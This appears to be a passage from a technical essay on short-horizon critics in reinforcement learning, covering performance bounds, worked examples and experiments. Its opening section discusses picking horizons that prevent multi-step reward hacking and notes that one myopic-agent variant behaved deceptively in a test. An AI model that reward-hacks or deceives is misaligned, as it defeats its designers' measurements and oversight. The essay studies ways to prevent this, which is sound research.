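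### Choosing a safe horizon

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could see which horizons were safe because they had designed the hack. A designer who doesn't know the hack can't identify safe horizons this way. The forum post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* objects to time limits in general on these grounds. If the limit is too short, the agent may be too weak to compete with others, and if it is too long, the agent may be able to deceive. The post admits to having no idea how to estimate the right value. Farquhar and colleagues concede that designers won't know how complex a hack is and will have to make a conservative estimate.

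Instead of a time limit, the post proposes an agent that assumes its action can't affect any agent's later decisions, including its own. Such an agent has no reason to deceive anyone, but it also has no reason to ask a person to open a door. A version that takes account of one further decision before applying the assumption already behaved deceptively in one of the post's test problems.

A designer can find the lower end of the range by testing, starting with a horizon of 1 and lengthening it until the agent is good enough at its task. The upper end is harder to find because a successful hack also raises the measured return. In the invented example, that return stays at 0.96 for every horizon from 4 to 11 and rises to 1.88 at 12, so a designer who picked the horizon with the best return would pick one that leads to hacking. To detect the problem, the designer needs a measure of success that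 was not used in training, like the separate tests in the coding experiment.

There also seems to be no published test of MONA on language-model tasks of more than two steps, so it is unclear how these results scale to longer tasks. In the comments on their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues say they tried more realistic settings at the start of the project but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step training to work. They expected this to be easier by 2025, but the core team had moved on to other work and hoped others would continue.

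## How much performance does a short-range critic give up?

Depending on the task, an agent with a short-range critic may lose none or almost all of the reward that a far-sighted agent would earn. General guarantees exist, but they are not very informative for windows shorter than a few hundred steps. Experimental results are more encouraging, though most come from small tasks in which the important rewards are never far away.

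### What the mathematics guarantees

Suppose the model and the critic are exact, the discount γ is below 1, and every reward is between −R_max and R_max. De Asis and colleagues note that cutting a return off after h steps then changes a value by at most γʰR_max/(1 − γ). This bounds the prediction error, but the loss from acting on the prediction can be larger because the agent may make a similar mistake at every step.

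A planner with window H scores an action by adding its reward to the discounted (H − 1)-step value of the next state. Each score is therefore wrong by at most γᴴR_max/(1 − γ). In the worst case the planner overrates the action it picks by this much and underrates the best action by the same amount, so one decision costs at most twice the error. Summing this cost over all later decisions, with discounting, multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ):

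$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma^H R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

If rewards are never negative, a better argument is available. Adding a step to the window can't lower a value, so V^H is at least as large as V^{H−1} in every state. When the planner picks an action, it counts on earning the (H − 1)-step value from the next state. Once it gets there it has a full window of H steps again, and its new plan is worth at least as much as the remainder of the old one. Repeating this argument shows that the agent's actual return is at least V^H. The best possible return exceeds V^H by at most the cut-off error, so

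$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma^H R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{if no reward is negative.}$$

Both bounds apply to an agent that replans at every step, so they already include anything it loses by abandoning its plans.

The general bound is much looser than necessary. Adding the same constant to every reward raises all H-step scores equally, so it changes neither the planner's choices nor its loss. This holds if an episode that has ended is treated as earning zero on every later step, with the constant added there too. Adding R_max shifts rewards from between −R_max and R_max to between 0 and 2R_max. The bound for non-negative rewards then gives a loss of at most 2γᴴR_max/(1 − γ). The table shows all three bounds for γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1.

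| Window H | Rewards −1 to 1, general bound | Rewards −1 to 1, after adding a constant | Rewards 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18,088 | 181 | 90 |
| 67 | 10,200 | 102 | 51 |
| 459 | 198 | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| 528 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 986 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 takes a window of 986 steps under the general bound and 459 under the bound for non-negative rewards. With rewards between −1 and 1, no agent can lose more than 200, so the general bound is uninformative for windows shorter than 459 steps. A 3-step search with a 64-step critic has a window of 67 steps, so even the bound for non-negative rewards allows a loss of 51 out of a possible 100.

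The bounds in the last two columns can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose one path gives a tiny reward immediately and then nothing, while another gives nothing for H steps and then a reward of 1 per step forever. An agent with window H takes the first path and loses almost exactly γᴴ/(1 − γ) in discounted return.

A shorter window can be enough if we know the largest value any state can have. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application* (2025), a theoretical paper on how much data an agent needs to learn a good policy, uses the fact that if every value lies between 0 and V_max, the rewards after step H are worth at most γᴴV_max. In the warehouse, the robot earns 100 points only once, for the delivery, so no state is worth more than 100. The earlier calculation allowed for 100 points on every later step, and needed a window of 665 steps to guarantee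 that the robot turns right at the fork. Using V_max reduces this to 207 steps, close to the 200 that the robot needs.

### Three unpaid steps

A small example shows how a single extra step can matter. An agent can collect, which earns 1 point per step, or build, which earns nothing for three steps and then 10 points per step forever. Progress on building is never lost. With a discount of 0.99, collecting forever is worth 100 points and building immediately is worth 970.

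With a 3-step window, building is worth 0 and collecting is worth 2.97, so the agent collects. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it never builds. With a 4-step window, building is worth 9.70 and collecting is worth 3.94, so the agent builds and loses nothing. If somebody else had done the first step of building, the agent with the 3-step window would have finished building, because the first payment would have been within its window.

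The size of the payment also affects how long the window has to be.

| Pay per step after building | Shortest window that builds | Loss from never building |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 7 | 94 |
| 10 | 4 | 870 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 96,930 |

Small improvements take a long time to make up for the reward lost during the three steps without reward, so a short window misses them, but the agent loses little by missing them. Large improvements make up for that loss quickly once their rewards begin. The large losses happen when the window ends before the first reward arrives, because no later reward, however large, can then affect the agent's choice. The limitation that keeps an agent from blocking a camera in order to cheat later also keeps it from giving up some reward now for a worthwhile gain later.

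A penalty beyond the critic's window can do as much damage as a reward beyond it, and replanning helps only if the agent can still undo what it has done. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) describe an agent that chooses on each step between a point and nothing. If it ever takes a point, it receives a penalty at the end, just beyond its initial window. Suppose there are four choices and the penalty is 100. An agent with a 4-step window takes a point immediately. On the next step the penalty is within its window but can no longer be avoided, so the agent takes the remaining points and finishes with −96. An agent with a longer window takes no points and finishes with 0.

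### Checking a window from its own critics

A designer who has learned every horizon up to H can get a better guarantee than the general ones. A standard result about value iteration compares the H-step and (H − 1)-step values in every state:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big[\max_s\big(V^H(s)-V^{H-1}(s)\big)-\min_s\big(V^H(s)-V^{H-1}(s)\big)\Big]$$

Each difference is what the agent would gain from one more step in its window. If the gain is the same in every state, neither that step nor any later one gives the agent a reason to prefer one state to another. The build-or-collect example has four states to check, from nothing built to fully built.

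| Window | Smallest gain from the last step | Largest gain | Loss is at most | Actual loss from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 9.80 | 873 | 870 |
| 4 | 6.73 | 9.70 | 294 | 0 |
| 5 | 9.61 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 |

The test proves that the agent loses nothing with a window of 5. For the same window, the general bound for non-negative rewards allows a loss of up to 951.

However, the test requires accurate values in every state the agent could reach. In the warehouse, lengthening the window by one step adds a lot to the value of a state whose distance from the delivery equals the new window. A robot that has always turned left for the parcel has never visited that state, so comparing values only in states it has visited would wrongly suggest that its window was long enough.

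The test also suggests which tasks suit a short-range critic. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for properties of the rewards and of the environment's behaviour that limit the loss when the model is accurate. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) build on two of these properties: how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state, and how much the long-run value differs between states. If either is zero, an agent that considers only the next reward loses nothing. Their example is a recommender system whose current recommendation doesn't affect how well later ones do. Neither property is zero in the build-or-collect example, because the agent's choice decides which state comes next, and the long-run value is 970 with nothing built and 1,000 with everything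 built.

### When a shorter window does better

These guarantees assume an exact critic. If the critic has errors, a longer horizon can be worse, and the bounds suggest that a small error can be enough. When the critic at the leaves is wrong by at most ε, a planner that searches d steps can lose a further 2γᵈε/(1 − γ). For a 3-step search with a discount of 0.99, this is about 194ε.

If rewards are again between 0 and 1, the cut-off in a 64-step critic could reduce the planner's return by up to 51 points. An ordinary critic has no cut-off, but its worst-case loss would be as large if its error were just 0.26 higher than the 64-step critic's, a small difference for values that can reach 100. Neither planner is likely to do as badly as its worst case, but this is why a critic with the right objective and slightly worse predictions need not produce the better agent.

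Random outcomes are one source of error. Suppose two actions differ by 1 point in the first reward and make no difference afterwards, and every reward varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. An agent tries each action 25 times, adds up the rewards that follow each try, and picks the action with the higher average total. It picks the wrong action about 0.02% of the time if it counts only the first reward, but 36% of the time if it counts 100 rewards, because the variation in the later rewards makes the difference in the first hard to detect.

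Too little data has a similar effect on an agent that plans with a learned model. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) compare this with overfitting, where a flexible statistical model fits chance patterns in its training data. They evaluate the agent with a discount of 0.99 and vary only the discount it plans with. When the planning discount is 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so if the rewards are known, errors in the rest of the model don't affect its choice. As the planning discount rises, more policies are optimal under at least one possible model. With 10 states and two actions, under mild conditions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can be optimal as the planning discount approaches 1, and the agent may choose the wrong one because of chance patterns in its data.

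The bound on the loss has two parts. One shrinks as the planning discount approaches 0.99, because the agent is then optimising the right quantity. The other measures how much errors in the model can affect the agent's plan, so it grows with the planning discount and shrinks with more data. The best planning horizon therefore gets longer as the agent collects more data.

Jiang and colleagues also tested this on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and two actions. For each problem they created data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 short sequences of random actions, fitted a model to the data and planned with it. The best planning discount could be well below 0.99, and it tended to rise with the amount of data.

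More data doesn't help as much if the agent can't tell which state it is in. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states each and then merged states so that the agent could distinguish only 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 of them. For each version, they found the smallest discount that still gave the best policy. This discount tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states. When all the states were merged into one, a discount of 0 was enough, since an agent that can't tell states apart can't benefit from reaching a better one.

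They then trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with five discounts from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of noise in the sensor readings. They trained 10 agents for each combination and tested each one on 100 new starting positions. With clean readings, the largest discount gave the best results. With moderate noise, agents with smaller discounts could do better. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task.

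Both papers shorten the horizon with a discount rather than a cut-off. The argument about noise applies to both methods, but an agent with any discount factor above 0 would still build if the payment were large enough. The results support using a shorter horizon when information is poor, but they don't show that a strict cut-off is the best way to shorten it.

### Experiments with a real cut-off

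The main test of cut-offs against discounts is a maze designed by De Asis and colleagues. The agent starts in the centre and loses 1 point per step until it reaches a corner. On each step, a random move has a 75% chance of replacing the one the agent chose. The shortest route takes 14 steps, but because of the random moves, even an optimal policy needs about 62 on average. De Asis and colleagues trained fixed-horizon Q-learning without a discount for horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 48, and ordinary Q-learning with discounts chosen to match those horizons. They stored the values in a table and did 100 runs of 100 episodes for each setting.

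The 16-step agent finished its episodes considerably faster than the agents with longer horizons, while the 8-step agent did poorly. The choice of discount made little difference for ordinary Q-learning. De Asis and colleagues suggest this is because a discounted return still includes some of the highly variable information from later steps.

A 16-step window works even though the journey takes 62 steps, because the agent only needs to tell a better move from a worse one. With an 8-step window, every action has a value of −8 when the agent is more than 8 steps from the goal corner, so the values don't help it choose. As De Asis explains in the later thesis, it first has to get within 8 steps of the goal by chance. A 16-step window just covers the 14-step route from the start. The chance of making 14 moves in a row without a slip is only about 1 in 100,000, but that is enough to make the exact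 value of a move towards the goal slightly higher than that of a move away from it.

A rerun of the experiment casts doubt on the advantage of 16 steps over longer horizons. In the bachelor's thesis *Exploring One-Step Fixed Horizon Q Learning in Tabular Stochastic Environments*, Ferguson points out that an average over the first 100 episodes includes the period when the agents are still learning. Ferguson trained the agents for 1,000 episodes and measured only the last 100.

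| Horizon | Steps per episode, step size 0.1 | Steps per episode, step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.3 | 188.5 |
| 16 | 72.4 | 97.6 |
| 32 | 72.3 | 94.7 |
| 48 | 73.3 | 94.7 |

With the smaller step size, the agents with horizons of 16, 32 and 48 steps did not differ significantly, and only the 8-step agent was worse. The original result therefore seems to show that an agent with a shorter horizon learns faster in this maze, not that it ends up with a better policy. The 16-step agent still needs only a third as many updates per step as the 48-step agent.

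Ferguson couldn't reproduce the original result for the 8-step agent, and some settings in the original paper are unclear. In Ferguson's version of the maze without slipping, all the agents settled at about 30 steps per episode, although the shortest route takes 14, so something other than the horizon was probably limiting their performance.

Short horizons looked even better on the random grids from the same project, where most horizons led to the same choice as the 64-step horizon. But an agent on an 8 × 8 grid can reach any square in at most 14 moves, so every reward is soon within its window and few mistakes are permanent. The grids have neither long corridors nor three unrewarded steps before the first reward.

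De Asis and colleagues also used neural networks on a larger task, landing a simulated spacecraft. They compared a 64-step fixed-horizon agent with a standard deep Q-network over 30 runs of 500,000 frames, or about 1,000 episodes each. With both methods tuned, the fixed-horizon agent improved more steadily, varied less between runs and collected more reward during training. Without a discount, the Q-network diverged immediately, while the fixed-horizon agent was much less affected. A target network helped the Q-network slightly, but it remained well behind.

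An average episode lasted about 500 frames, so the fixed-horizon agent ignored most of what was to come and still did better. The shorter objective may not have been the reason. Predicting all 64 horizons may have improved the network's features, and the agent's values were also more accurate. In sample episodes, the Q-network tended to overestimate its return, while the fixed-horizon predictions matched the rewards fairly well. An ordinary critic with similar accuracy might have done as well or better.

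The longest horizon isn't always the best guide during training. In De Asis's thesis, the voting agent earned more on the five-state chain than an agent that followed only the longest horizon. The longest horizon was 10 steps, twice the length of the chain, so its exact values would have been enough to act optimally. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 episodes, De Asis measured the longest horizon that agreed with the winning vote to estimate how far ahead the agent was effectively looking. That horizon rose from about 9.5 to nearly 10 steps. With only two actions, untrained horizons often agree by chance, so this is weak evidence that the agent gradually looked further ahead.

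*Deep reinforcement learning for separation control in turbulent wind-tunnel flow* (2026) tested a truncated return on physical equipment. Agents learned to control a turbulent airflow and were judged by the share of forward flow at a sensor. The agent trained on the truncated return reached its best performance around the 20th episode and stayed close to it, while the agent trained on an infinite-horizon return kept fluctuating and ended up performing worse. The paper suggests that the shorter window made it easier to connect each action with its effects. As in the maze, a far-sighted agent might have caught up with unlimited data.

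### Shorter backups with the same objective

Much recent work on "horizon reduction" keeps the whole return as the objective and reduces the number of updates needed to carry information from a distant reward to the present state. It does this by lengthening the backup, the calculation that produces a training target, so that the target includes more observed rewards before a prediction stands in for the rest.

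Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) show the difference with a simulated combination lock in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. In each of a series of states, the agent has to press the correct one of two buttons. A correct press moves it forward and a wrong one sends it back to the start. It loses 1 point per step until it reaches the end. Park and colleagues trained one Q-network with 1-step backups and another with 64-step backups, on locks with between 256 and 4,096 states. Both networks were trained to estimate the same values, but the 1-step network's performance fell faster as the locks got longer. The 1-step network matched its training targets about as well as the 64-step network did, but its predictions were much further from the true values because small errors had built up from one prediction to the next.

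A fixed-horizon critic trained with one-step backups would also limit this build-up, because with a horizon of 64, an error can pass through at most 64 predictions. But the critic would give both buttons a value of −64 in any state more than 64 steps from the end, so its values couldn't be used to choose the correct one. With 64-step backups instead, a 4,096-state lock also takes only 64 predictions from one end to the other, and the agent still learns about the reward at the end.

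Park and colleagues also tested much harder tasks, such as moving eight cubes with a robot arm and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. The agents learned from up to a billion recorded steps. None of the four standard methods solved all of the tasks, even with larger networks of up to 591 million parameters. Longer backups substantially improved the results on many tasks. On others, the agent also needed a policy that first chose an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it. Only a method that combined the two made real progress on all four tasks, but it didn't master them.

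Given these results, a designer who only wants accurate long-range values could use longer backups instead of cutting the objective short. The cut-off is still needed if the designer wants the agent to ignore distant rewards, because longer backups will make the agent pursue those rewards more effectively.

Longer backups aren't always better either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026), an agent that controlled a spacecraft's orientation earned a typical return of 3,184 with 1-step backups, 10,492 with 3 steps, 9,250 with 5 and 4,483 with 10. Three steps lasted about a fifth of a second, but each target ended with a prediction of the rest of the return, so the agent still took later rewards into account.

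Long backups can misvalue an action because their estimates depend on what happened to follow it in the data. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* illustrates this with a 4 × 4 grid and recordings of two poor routes. The best route combines parts of both. One recorded route starts with a good move but soon runs into a penalty, so a 3-step backup undervalues that move.

The paper's method, VAST, learns to predict the reward collected between a state and a later state exactly k steps away. It then looks for the best combination of k and later state by maximising

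$$G(s, s_k, k) + \gamma^k V(s_k)$$

where G is the predicted reward over the k steps and V is an ordinary value for everything after them. G is close to a fixed-horizon critic, except that it also depends on where the agent ends up. Adding V brings back the rest of the return, so the method has no cut-off, whatever limit the designer sets on k. On 50 simulated robot tasks, VAST matched or beat the methods it was compared with, and its advantage was largest on the long, complex ones. One possible weakness is that the formula picks the best later state among those the agent could reach. If outcomes are random, that may credit the agent with good luck it can't choose to have.
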